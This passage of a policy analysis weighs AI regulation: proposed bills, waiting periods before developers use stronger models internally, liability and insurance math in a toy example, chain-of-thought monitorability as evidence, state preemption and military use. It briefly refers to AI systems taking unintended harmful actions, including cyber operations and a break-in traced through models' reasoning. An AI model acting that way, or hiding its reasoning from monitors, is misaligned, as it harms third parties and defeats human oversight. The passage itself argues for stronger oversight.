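| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Release comes after the developer may have used the model for its own research |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

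A rule must cover what companies do with unreleased models if it is to change the incentive in AI research. Amodei proposes that the government be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. Lifland supports both ideas but would make the wait longer. He estimates that Amodei's version, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

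A waiting period would reduce the competitive disadvantage of keeping an AI's plans familiar, though it wouldn't require anyone to do so. If no competitor can use its newest model for research for 90 days, a developer that spends those days examining its own model's plans doesn't fall behind. A safety measure that takes 60 days wouldn't set the developer back under a 90-day wait, but without the wait it would be a serious disadvantage.

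Liability could have the same effect without telling developers how to train their models. In the toy example, making the developer pay for 17.5% of the harm to others was enough. If courts could trace only half the harm to its source, the developer would have to pay for 35% of what they traced. Bankruptcy limits the effect further. Suppose the $400 million of expected harm to others is a 1% chance of a $40 billion disaster, and the developer is worth $5 billion. Its expected payment is then at most $50 million, less than the $70 million it gains by dropping human approval, so it would drop approval even if the law made it liable for all the harm. Compulsory insurance could close this gap if insurers could estimate the risk and afford the claim.

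The effect of liability also depends on the legal standard. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obey AI regulations. He wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned. To decide what care is reasonable, a court will probably look at what similar companies do. If none of them uses approval-based training, a company is unlikely to lose a case for failing to use it. Liability for unintended actions, as in the SAFE AI Act, could avoid this problem if courts didn't also have to find the developer careless.

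Courts also need evidence of what happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the July break-in. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that capability gains must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. If reasoning becomes harder to read, developers may pay for less of the harm they cause, which would give them still less reason to be careful. Constantin describes a partial remedy in the EU, whose code of practice turns the request to evaluate and report monitorability into a filing with the EU's AI Office.

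State law currently provides some of the pressure, so a weak federal law that overrides it could make matters worse. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill. Amodei now says federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. None of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

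A rule also has to distinguish between kinds of work. In the toy example, requiring approval for everything would stop the harmful cyber operations, but would also give up $38 million in benefits from theorems for no good reason. A better rule would require approval before actions that could do serious and irreversible harm to others, whatever the field. An AI could search for a proof by any method, but would need approval before accessing anyone else's computer.

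Even a rule like that would be hardest to apply to military planning, where the government is the customer and the people harmed usually can't sue it. A general who can't follow an AI's plan may still use it if the alternative is losing, especially if the enemy's AI doesn't have to wait for approval. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so neither government could expect to keep a restriction for long if it thought the other had dropped it. Domestic liability can't change that, so the two governments would need an agreement that each could verify, and inspecting how an army's software makes its plans is much harder than counting its missiles.
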